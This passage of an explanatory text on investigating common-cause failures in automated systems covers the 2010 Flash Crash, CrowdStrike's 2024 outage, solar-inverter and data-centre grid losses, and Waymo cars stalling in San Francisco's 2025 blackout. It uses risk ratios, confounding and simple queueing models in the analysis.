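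Contracts then began to change hands repeatedly, which the staffs called a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all E-mini volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. The price fell 1.7% over the same period.

By 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders in the E-mini totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the Senate that several participants then sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second and the price dropped 12.75 points. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points.

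CME's safeguard stops trading if the next trade would move the price by more than six points. It now stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter or cancel orders but no orders could execute. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the E-mini was at 1,056.75, down from 1,127.75 at 2:32. By 3:06 it was back up to 1,123.75.

Individual shares fared worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their systems to pause after unusually large price moves so that staff could check for bad data and excessive risk. According to the staff report, many of these systems paused at about the same time, and some firms then offered to buy less, lowered their prices or left the market. Each withdrawal worsened conditions for everyone else, as with the overvoltage relays in Spain.

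Sell orders with no minimum price were filled by whatever offers to buy remained, some of them placeholders that nobody expected to use. Accenture shares, which had traded near $40, sold for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

### Why a volume target can speed itself up

A seller who takes a fixed share of volume assumes that high volume means plenty of buyers, which is often a fair guess on an ordinary day. At 9% of volume, selling 75,000 contracts requires the market to trade about 833,000. The E-mini averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute on the three previous days. At that rate, the sale would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes.

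On 6 May the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 and a half minutes. If it kept to its target of 9% of trading volume, the market must have been trading about 29,000 contracts a minute, nearly five times the recent average. But much of that trading was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, and sales between fast traders add volume without adding lasting buyers.

The program's own sales could also raise the volume that it was following. Suppose other traders produce a base volume of B contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells leads to k further trades as intermediaries pass it on. If V is this minute's volume, the next minute's is

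next volume = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V

and volume settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k)).

If B is 20,000 and no contracts are resold, volume settles at about 22,000 and the program sells just under 2,000 contracts a minute. If each contract is resold five times, volume settles at about 43,500 and the program sells about 3,900 contracts a minute. Above roughly ten resales per contract, the formula has no steady level, and both volume and selling grow every minute until something else stops them.

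Real trading was less regular than this, and k would not have stayed constant, but the example shows why a limit on price or time matters. A program that sold a fixed number of contracts a minute would not have sped up when others traded more, and one with a minimum price would have stopped selling once the market fell below it.

An earlier sale by Waddell & Reed supports the point. It was one of only two single-day E-mini sales in the 12 months before the crash that were at least as large as the company's sale on the day of the crash. For the earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

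### Did fast traders make the fall worse?

Kirilenko and colleagues' account of fast traders' role in the crash changed in emphasis over seven years. In their December 2010 draft, they concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses "exacerbated market volatility", and they repeated this conclusion in a May 2011 draft. In 2014 they wrote that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the available prices ahead of slower traders. In the 2017 abstract, they said only that fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

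These statements do not contradict each other, because they address different questions. The 2010 draft already contained the finding that fast traders had not changed their behaviour. A program can follow the same rule all week and do harm only on the day when conditions make the rule harmful, as the Spanish solar plants did when they held their power factor constant. The 2017 abstract omitted the judgement about harm, but the paper kept most of the evidence behind it, including the finding that fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt and that prices fell significantly further as they did so.

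Kirilenko and colleagues tested for a change in behaviour by measuring, second by second, how each class's holdings moved with the price. Reduced to its core, the test is

change in holdings = a + b × (price change) + c × D × (price change)

where D is 1 during the fall and 0 at other times. If c is zero, the class responded to prices during the fall as it had before. The full version also included price changes from each of the previous 20 seconds and the traders' existing holdings. For fast traders, only one of the extra terms differed significantly from zero, and taken together they gave little sign of a change. For market makers the change was significant at the 1% level.

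Failing to detect a change does not prove that there was none. The fall lasted 808 seconds and the hot-potato trading only 14, so an average over the whole fall could hide unusual behaviour in those seconds. The 2010 draft does report an unusual amount of trading back and forth at that point. Combining 16 accounts can also hide a change in how one or two of them traded.

We have better evidence on how fast traders could speed up a fall without changing their usual behaviour. On the three calm days, they made about 34% of all aggressive sales. Their share was 55% in the last 100 contracts before the best buying price dropped, and 15% just after the drop. They were unusually good at selling just before a price disappeared. Kirilenko and colleagues found much the same behaviour on 6 May. In the 2014 draft, they argued that this behaviour brings a price change forward by only a few milliseconds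 in a calm market, but can worsen a fall when selling is one-sided.

Fast traders could hardly have stopped the crash by trading as usual. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts during the four days, and market makers' never exceeded 1,500. While prices were falling, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

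### Was the sell order too small to matter?

CME objected to the staff report's focus on one customer. In a statement on 1 October 2010, it said that the 75,000 contracts were about 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. It also pointed out that more than half of the order executed while the market was rising. This agrees with the staffs' figures, since about 40,000 of the contracts were still unsold when trading stopped.

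The percentages are a poor measure of the order's effect, however, because volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. The 16 fast traders traded over 1.4 million contracts that day but rarely held more than 3,000, while the fund's program only sold. It is fairer to compare the program's 35,000 contracts with the 33,944 by which fundamental selling exceeded fundamental buying during the fall. By that arithmetic, removing the program would have removed the whole imbalance.

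That calculation assumes that everybody else would have traded as they did, which is unlikely, because some buyers came in only after the price had fallen and because it had. It also applies equally to other sellers. Fundamental sellers as a group sold more than 80,000 contracts net during the fall, more than half of which came from sellers other than Waddell & Reed, and removing 35,000 of those contracts would have had the same effect on paper. CME's stronger argument is that many investors wanted to sell that afternoon. Waddell & Reed's order stood out for its size and speed, but the records can't show that the market would have held up without it.

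Analysts also disagree about how the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers for others to take and never accepted an existing bid, which would have put less direct pressure on the market. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers who obtained the fund's trading records, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. Their evidence is more direct because they did not need to guess which anonymous orders belonged to the fund.

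### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader who worked from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Sarao's program kept large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them as the price moved, so that they would probably never execute. Other traders who saw them might think heavy selling was coming and lower their own prices. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea doesn't establish how his orders affected the market on 6 May.

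The economists' trade records omit orders that never executed, so they can't be used to answer that question. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash* (2016) used order-book data that included every change in the ten best prices on each side, timed to the millisecond. It confirmed that sell orders heavily outnumbered buy orders before the crash, and that the excess lay deep in the book, at roughly the levels where Sarao was said to operate. Similar imbalances also occurred on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

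They then measured how much such an imbalance usually moves the price. For 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they compared changes in the order book over five seconds with the price change over the next five. An extra 2,400 sell contracts at the fourth to seventh levels, the typical size of Sarao's orders by the government's account, was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, and the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 6 May. They suggest that something else may have driven prices down while his program happened to be running.

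This is strong evidence against a large, immediate effect in ordinary conditions. It is weaker evidence against a slower effect in an already stressed market. Sarao's orders stayed in the book for long stretches that day, whereas the tests covered five seconds and, in a more elaborate version, about two minutes. An average over 34 days could also miss a threshold at which cautious buyers withdraw. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody could disprove afterwards that programs were monitoring the book for imbalances deep within it and that what they detected drove other traders out.

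The government's own timeline also complicates its case. It said Sarao switched off the program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, so his orders could have mattered only by weakening the market beforehand, as a latent condition rather than the trigger.

Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulation to test whether a crash could happen without Sarao. If the price has dropped by at least two steps over two periods, two simulated fast traders sell to everyone at the best buying price, then post new offers one step lower. A third agent stands for all other traders and buys and sells at random. A run lasts the equivalent of about 17 minutes and counts as a crash if the price moves 5% within about a minute.

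None of the 100 runs crashed when ordinary traders took 80% of the turns. When they took 50%, 53 runs crashed, and when they took 0.1%, all 100 did. The researchers then tilted the ordinary trading towards selling, to imitate the fund's order. This raised the number of crashes from 0 to 2 at the 80% level and from 53 to 68 at the 50% level. In this model, the absence of ordinary traders mattered much more than the extra selling.

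The simulation supports the claim that a large sale in a thin market is enough to cause a crash. It can't show that Sarao made no difference, because the model contains no spoofed orders to remove. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that fast traders chase falling prices. Later researchers have simulated the crash with more varied populations of traders.

### Broken links between markets

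Menkveld and Yueshen focus on the arbitrageurs. When these traders buy futures and sell SPY, they give a seller in Chicago indirect access to buyers in the much larger stock market. If they stop, the futures market has to absorb the selling alone. Aldrich and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen found that the normal relation between E-mini and SPY prices broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the halt, and did not return until about 2:53:33.

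The timing of the break in prices fits the steep final drop, but such a break can be a result of a crash as well as a cause. Aldrich and colleagues found that, until the halt, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange still shifted about 7 or 8 milliseconds after each price change in Chicago, close to the fastest that a signal could then travel between the two markets. Traders could therefore see the gap in prices, but apparently did not, or could not, trade enough to close it. The researchers conjecture that arbitrageurs had reached their risk limits after buying futures and selling shares for several minutes without a chance to reverse those trades. Confirming this would require data on the arbitrageurs' positions and limits.

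They also found a fault in the published prices. From about 2:42:45, some SPY trades made away from the exchanges reached the public record late, and the delay grew to 90 seconds. Until 2:46:18 these reports were not marked as late, so the published price flickered between the current level and a higher, outdated one. In 878 quarter-second intervals that day, the highest and lowest reported prices were more than 50 cents apart. None of the other 33 days had more than one such interval.

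Buying programs that detected the flicker might have withdrawn until it stopped. The rush of trading might equally have delayed the reports without the delays affecting anyone's decisions. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to know which price feeds each firm used and what its program did when the feeds disagreed. Aldrich and colleagues treat the question as open.

The same uncertainty applies to the five-second halt, which many accounts credit with ending the crash. In the 2010 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the E-mini rose rapidly from 2:45:38, five seconds after trading resumed. Aldrich and colleagues find that the market kept drifting down at first and turned about 15 seconds after the restart, when the faulty SPY reports also paused. A halt gives buyers time to notice a low price and place orders, so it is a plausible cause of the recovery, but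 investigators can't tell from one crash with one halt what would have happened without it.

### Facts and the meaning of "cause"

Better records could settle several of these disputes. They could show whether the fund's program accepted prices other traders had already posted, and whether arbitrageurs stopped because they had reached their limits or for some other reason. Trading firms' code and logs, if anyone kept them, would show whether the firms responded to Sarao's orders.

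Other disagreements would remain even if the trading records were perfect. Suppose everyone accepted that fast traders followed their usual rules and that the price would have fallen less if they had stopped selling. One investigator could say that they did not cause the crash because they did nothing unusual, and another that they contributed to it because they made the fall larger. Both would be right by their own definitions of a cause. The definition matters in practice because an investigator who looks only for changes in behaviour will not consider changing the usual rules.

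The cause investigators identify also depends on what they compare the sale with. If they compare it with no sale at all, they will identify the fund's order as the cause, but if they compare it with the same company's earlier sale, which took over five hours, they will identify the way the company executed the order. The second comparison is more useful to a regulator because investors will always need to sell large holdings.

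Courts also consider whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have expected his orders to produce it. That affects what he should be held responsible for, but not whether his orders moved the price. An engineer who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know about unforeseeable causes as much as foreseeable ones.

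Public accounts often reduced the staff report's explanation to a single large trade, although the staffs had also described nervous markets, a loss of buyers and automated systems that paused. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement issued the day after the report was published, that "there was no one culprit". Regulators acted before the causes were agreed on. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on limits to how far a single stock's price could move before trading in it paused.

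### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

Investigators of a later event had detailed trading records but still found no trigger. On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 16 basis points and then rebounded, with no news to explain it. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier. Five bodies, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the CFTC and the SEC, published a joint staff report on the event in July 2015.

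The staffs had account-level data from the main electronic markets for Treasury bonds and futures. They grouped accounts by type of firm, such as banks and specialist trading firms, whereas Kirilenko and colleagues had grouped them by trading pattern. Grouping by firm type makes it easier to connect behaviour to a business and its regulator, but it can put firms with very different strategies in the same group.

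The staffs found that the number of waiting orders had shrunk before the sharpest move. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and some briefly offered only to buy or only to sell. Specialist trading firms kept trading but offered smaller quantities. The staffs described several conditions that together left the market unable to absorb a burst of one-sided trading, and they named no single cause.

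The 2010 inquiry had an obvious candidate for a trigger, an order that produced the year's largest one-day net change in any trader's E-mini position. Investigators found no such order in 2014, so they could describe the latent conditions but not the event that set them off. They said so, as an inquiry in that position should, because the largest trade in any 12-minute period will look suspicious to someone searching for a cause afterwards.

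### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The 2010 investigators had one complete source for futures but had to assemble the share-trading records from many exchanges and brokers. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published 12 days after the crash, described the collection of trading data as neither standardised nor fully automated. The final report took almost five months.

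In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It follows each order in US-listed shares and options from the moment a broker receives it, through every change and transfer between venues, to its execution or cancellation. A common customer code links one trader's orders at different brokers. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The database records both cancelled orders and the accounts behind them, whereas the economists and Aldrich's team each had only one of these kinds of evidence. Brokers' clocks may still be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, so the sequence of some events at different firms remains uncertain.

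The database has drawn objections over privacy and cost. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers, but investigators can still follow a customer by code and ask the broker for the name. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's arrangement for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers, though the ruling did not shut the database down. The SEC also began a wider review of the system that year.

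The Consolidated Audit Trail would cover only part of a repeat of either event, because it includes neither futures, such as the E-mini, nor government debt, such as Treasury bonds. If another crash began in Chicago's futures market, investigators would have to match the trail's records of share orders with CME's records of futures orders, which use different account codes, to see whether the same firm had stopped buying in both markets.

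## Comparing the systems that failed with those that did not

Logs and trading records show what each system did, but often not why one system failed while another in similar conditions kept working. To find out, investigators borrow a method from epidemiology. If 40 of 100 wedding guests fall ill, an epidemiologist asks all 100 what they ate, including the 60 who stayed well.

For automated systems, the investigator draws up a table with one row for each system, whether or not it failed. The columns record its software version, supplier, settings, location and the inputs it received just before the event. The investigator then calculates, for each trait,

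risk ratio = (share that failed among systems with the trait) / (share that failed among systems without it)

A ratio well above 1 makes the trait a candidate for the coupling factor, but there may be another reason for the difference.

### When location looks like firmware

Suppose there are 1,000 controllers near a power line, of which 400 run version A of the firmware (the software built into a device) and 600 run version B. A short circuit on the line trips some of the controllers.

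| Controllers that tripped | Firmware A | Firmware B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 182 of 400 (45.5%) | 48 of 600 (8%) |
| Near the fault | 180 of 360 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Far from the fault | 2 of 40 (5%) | 28 of 560 (5%) |

Overall, controllers running firmware A tripped at 5.7 times the rate of those running firmware B. Within each zone, however, the two groups tripped at the same rate. A looks worse only because 90% of its controllers were near the fault, compared with 7% of B's. Distance is a confounder, a factor that affects the outcome and is also associated with the suspected trait. If the owners replaced A with B everywhere, they should still expect about 230 trips in a similar event.

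An investigator who collected records only from the controllers that tripped would probably blame firmware A, since 79% of them ran it. But near the fault, 90% of the controllers that tripped ran firmware A, and so did 90% of those that did not trip.

Equal rates don't fully rule out the firmware as a cause, because only 40 version A controllers were far from the fault. Two trips among 40 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 0.6% and 17%, so version A could be considerably worse at a distance even though the observed rates are equal.

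Investigators can also correct for the wrong thing. Suppose firmware A made controllers trip by misreading the voltage as too low. If investigators grouped controllers by the voltage each recorded, those running A and B might trip equally often within each group, and the faulty firmware would look harmless. It is safer to group them by something the firmware can't affect, such as distance or the voltage on an independent instrument.

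### The CrowdStrike update

The computer outage of 19 July 2024 allowed an unusually clean comparison. CrowdStrike's security software runs a program called a sensor on each customer's machine, and the company regularly sends the sensors small files that describe new methods of attack. At 04:09 UTC it released a faulty file, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at about 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

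Five days later, CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) identified the machines at risk as Windows machines that ran version 7.11 or later of the sensor and received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27. Mac and Linux machines did not crash. Neither did Windows machines that first connected after 05:27, although many of them presumably ran the same versions of Windows and the sensor.

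That last comparison shows that neither Windows nor the sensor alone was enough to cause the failure. CrowdStrike had released four files of the same type in March and April, and all had worked, so the explanation had to include something new in the July file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* identified copies stamped 05:27 or later as good, so customers could tell the good version of the July file from the faulty one.

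Comparing crash rates by country or type of machine could have misled investigators, because any large differences might only have reflected which machines were online during those 78 minutes. The file went out just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so office computers were more likely to be on in Australia than in America. Servers that run all night were at risk everywhere.

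The comparison identified the file, and CrowdStrike's engineers then found the mechanism. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a feature introduced with sensor 7.11 in February expected 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch was a latent condition because the earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The July file required the sensor to check for a particular value. The sensor therefore tried to read an entry that did not exist, and Windows crashed. A crash dump, the copy of memory that Windows saves when it fails, confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had tried to read an invalid address.

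CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they too accepted any value for the 21st input. The program that checked new files before release was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began to release these files in stages, starting with a small group of machines. A staged release limits the damage and lets engineers compare machines with and without the new file while the failure is still under way. If machines in the first group crash and similar machines outside it don't, the new file is probably the cause.

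The company also gave customers control over when they receive such files. Previously, customers could keep some machines on an older version of the sensor but could not choose when the files arrived, so a customer that had staggered its sensor versions could still lose every machine running 7.11 or later.

CrowdStrike says this scenario can no longer recur, but its assurance covers only one mismatch in one product. Similar failures have happened elsewhere. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, sent its network a configuration file that was too large for the software that read it. The software failed, and many websites went offline.

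### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut Fire

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut Fire spread towards a group of major power lines in Southern California. It caused 15 faults (short circuits and similar failures), four of which led to a significant loss of solar power. The worst fault, at 11:45, caused a loss of 1,178 MW. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) found that the solar plants' inverters had stopped supplying power in response to the fault, which had not cut any of the plants off from the grid.

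NERC and the western region's reliability body ran the inquiry together, and inverter manufacturers sat on the task force. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists data from 26 solar developments and 10 manufacturers. The task force divided the loss among three responses:

| Response | Approximate loss | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Trip on low frequency | 700 MW | A false reading of 57 Hz or less |
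| Pause in output | 450 MW | Voltage below 90% of normal |
| Trip on excess direct current | 100 MW | Not yet explained in 2017 |

The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 1,178 MW.

The largest loss came from a measurement error. Normal frequency in North America is 60 Hz, and that morning it never fell below 59.867 Hz. But the fault distorted the voltage waveform for about 40 milliseconds, and some inverters calculated the frequency from a very short stretch of the waveform. They registered a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped within 10 milliseconds, as their settings required.

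It would have been hard to prove this from the plants' behaviour alone. Plants near a fault receive a more distorted waveform, so a model that happened to be common near the Cajon Pass would look unusually sensitive, like firmware A. The manufacturers avoided this problem by playing waveforms that substations had recorded during the fault into their own inverters. One model calculated a frequency very close to its 57 Hz trip setting. Differences in distance could not explain the result, because the input came from the recordings rather than from each plant's location.

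But the recordings came from transmission substations, and a plant's own transformers can alter a waveform before it reaches the inverters. The test is therefore better evidence of how the false reading arose than of exactly how many megawatts were lost because of it.

The shared setting came from a misunderstanding of NERC's rule for generators. The rule contained a table with the words "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below. NERC meant that plants were allowed to disconnect at that point, but many manufacturers thought they were required to. Companies that had never shared code could therefore arrive at the same setting.

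The task force could also compare the faults with one another. All 15 were of roughly the same size and duration, but only four reduced solar output. The one at 11:45 ran between two of the line's conductors. The other three ran from one conductor to the ground and caused losses of between 30 and 311 MW. Faults between conductors do disturb the waveform more, but the later losses may have been smaller partly because three plants with 400 MW stayed off until the next day, reportedly on the grid operator's orders, and so could not fail again. A fault to ground the following February caused a larger loss, of 543 MW.

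Some of the other 11 faults may also have reduced solar output. The control-room system measured that output about once every four seconds, and an inverter can pause and recover in less time than that. NERC warned that the system might have missed some losses. If so, the task force's "unaffected" group wrongly included faults that had caused losses.

The manufacturer of the suspect model agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. NERC recommended that inverters that pause when the voltage is abnormal return to full output within five seconds. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* notes that NERC followed the report with an industry alert. Some older equipment was harder to fix, and at least one manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep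 supplying current at low voltage.

Once the grid companies knew what to look for, they found that such losses were common. The 2017 report lists eleven, including the four on the day of the fire, and larger ones followed. NERC's *San Fernando Disturbance Report* (2020) describes another widespread loss in Southern California in July 2020. A speaker on a Western Power Pool podcast put it at about 1,000 MW and counted it as the fifth major event. Texas lost more than 1,100 MW in May 2021, some of it at plants up to 200 miles from the fault (NERC, 2021). NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* (2023) describes a similar event in southwest Utah in April 2023. Renewable plants also disconnected in the Iberian blackout of 2025, though the problem there was high voltage.

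The replay test may have identified the right cause despite these repeats. A longer delay on one model's frequency trip could remove the false readings, but it could not stop inverters from pausing at low voltage, as most of those installed in 2016 did.

### The counting rule in Northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated. Equipment at each end of the line switched it off, then switched it back on several times in case the fault had cleared. This automatic reclosing is routine because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear themselves. This one did not, so each attempt caused another fault. There were six faults in 82 seconds, and during each the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for up to 66 milliseconds.

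About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that all of it came from data centres and that no utility equipment had disconnected them. They had moved themselves to backup power. NERC's staff talked to the owners and learned of three common arrangements, each of which would look different from the grid:

| Arrangement | When it leaves the grid | When it returns |
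|---|---|---|
| Battery backup | At a voltage dip | Automatically, soon after the dip |
| Flywheel that starts a diesel engine | At a voltage dip | Usually when staff switch it back |
| Counting rule | Typically at the third dip within a minute | When staff switch it back |

About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. With batteries alone, the demand would have returned within moments, and flywheels should have taken over at the first dip. Only the counting rule, which disconnects a site after three dips within a minute, explains both the timing and the long absence. Bauer (2025), in a presentation for NERC, called it "3 strikes you're out". The first three dips came within 16 seconds. The third lasted 58 milliseconds, less than the 66 milliseconds of the second, so its length doesn't explain why so many sites disconnected then and not earlier.

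The rule makes sense for one building, because three dips in a minute may be the start of a longer power cut, and switching to a generator does little harm compared with losing the computers. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. He blames the industry's copying of its reference designs from campus to campus, which meant that thousands of devices would respond alike. The designers also had not coordinated the counting rule with the utility's reclosing, which could cause three dips in quick succession when a single part broke.

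NERC based its explanation on the timing and the owners' accounts, not on a comparison of sites. Its review doesn't report how many data centres experienced the same dips and stayed on the grid, or how many of those used the rule. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a risk ratio or tell whether some other feature protected the sites that stayed. Bauer listed understanding how all facilities respond to such dips as a remaining need.

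Remedies came slowly. In January 2025 NERC advised utilities to study how much demand a fault might remove and to allow for this when setting automatic reclosing. It issued a formal alert that September, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that very few utilities were following the recommendations or planning to. In May 2026 NERC went further and, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), required the companies it regulates to carry out seven actions. Data centres were not yet subject to its standards.

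Meanwhile the failures continued. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, records another loss of about 1,500 MW in the same area on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026 it had its largest yet, about 3,800 MW. A conductor had pulled loose from a 230 kV line, and the line again reclosed repeatedly onto a fault. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented the preliminary findings with the local utility, Dominion:

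| Recorded time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | Fault, then an immediate failed reclosing |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Two more failed reclosings |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW leaves the grid |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Last two failed reclosings |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |

The first wave is roughly what the counting rule would produce. The third dip came at 07:56:25, eight seconds before the recorded loss, and a measurement delay might explain the gap. But the preliminary findings say only that the cause was probably the way data centres respond to abnormal voltage, and don't mention the rule.

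PJM and Dominion say the first wave caused the second, because the loss of 2,970 MW of demand raised the voltage and the high voltage made more data centres transfer off the grid. That would make the event a cascade as well as a common-cause failure. But the last two reclosings also caused voltage dips 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, and those dips could have triggered it. To distinguish the two explanations, investigators would need each site's own record of the condition that made it transfer.

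Six days before this event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC, which it oversees, to file the first binding standards for such sites by the end of 2026. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. The first standards were not due to specify how large a dip a data centre must tolerate, a requirement PJM expected in 2027. Texas's own requirements took effect earlier, on 1 August 2026.

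### Traits that comparison can't separate

In the firmware example, the investigator could separate the effect of firmware from that of distance because each zone contained both versions. If all 400 A controllers had been near the fault and all 600 B controllers far away, neither zone would have had both versions to compare. Real systems often come close to this arrangement. One developer may build a solar plant with one inverter model, one set of settings and one maintenance contractor, and if the whole plant trips, all three are equally plausible causes.

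Collecting more traits doesn't necessarily help. An investigator who tests 40 traits unrelated to the failure, and takes seriously any difference that would arise by chance one time in 20, should expect two false leads. A trait found this way needs other evidence to support it, such as a crash dump, a replayed waveform or a second event.

This method can't find a trait that every system shares. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the example of a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung-cancer patients with healthy people there would conclude that the disease was genetic, since only inherited differences would separate the two groups. Similarly, all 1,000 controllers in the example might have been set to trip without delay. The comparison would then point only to distance, even if a delay of a tenth of a second would have prevented every trip.

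To detect a trait that every system in the group shares, investigators have to look outside the group. They might find another region where controllers have a delay, or an earlier event from before the setting became universal, just as CrowdStrike's engineers could look back to files that had worked. Owners can also create a comparison by adding the delay to half of the controllers, chosen at random. Random choice would divide both firmware versions and both zones about evenly between the halves, so a large difference between the halves at the next fault would be hard to explain by anything but the delay.

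## Reports from the operators of robotaxis and AI agents

To compare failed and unharmed systems, investigators need records of both. In Spain, they could ask many plant owners and several grid companies for records, and check one company's measurements against another's. A robotaxi company typically runs the cars, writes their software and stores their logs, so only that company can make the full comparison.

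Single ownership makes the company's own inquiry easier, because its cars record the same things in the same format and its engineers know which software each one was running. But outsiders depend on what the company discloses. It can choose which hours and streets to count and which details to leave out, and it may have fines, lawsuits or a permit at stake. Outsiders can give more weight to statements that count against the company than to those that favour it, and they can look for records it doesn't control, such as emergency calls.

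### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation failure at PG&E, the local utility, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in traffic lanes and intersections.

The most detailed accounts come from filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless passenger services. A commission judge asked how many vehicles had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo (2026) answered on 30 January. Two weeks later the city's transport agency replied, also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

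Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The two filings together give this sequence of events:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights are dark, but the cars have no notable trouble with them | Waymo |
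| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| After 5:14 p.m. | A disabled Waymo car stops an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
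| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew's route, and are still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |

The backlog that Waymo describes can't explain the car at the substation, which was blocking traffic more than two hours before the backlog began. Suspending the service stopped new rides, but cars still on the road might have had to cross dark intersections to reach a depot, which could explain the late peak in reports. Some people may also have reported stopped cars late.

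### How a cautious rule overloaded the staff

A single car does little harm by waiting ten seconds for a person to check an intersection. In an earlier public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo explained that it had introduced these checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and requests for checks spiked.

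A simple model shows how the size of the fleet matters. Suppose N cars are driving in the dark area, the staff can answer c requests a minute, and each car drives for T minutes on average between requests. When the staff are fully occupied, each car gets an answer once every N / c minutes. It spends T of those minutes driving and the rest waiting, so

average wait = N / c − T.

If the result is negative, the staff can keep up and no lasting queue forms.

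Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or the time that cars spent waiting, so the figures in this example are invented. If the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and each car drives for four minutes between requests, a fleet of 100 cars causes no lasting queue. With 200 cars, the average wait is one minute. With 400, it is six minutes and about 240 cars are standing still at any moment, although each car follows the same rule as before.

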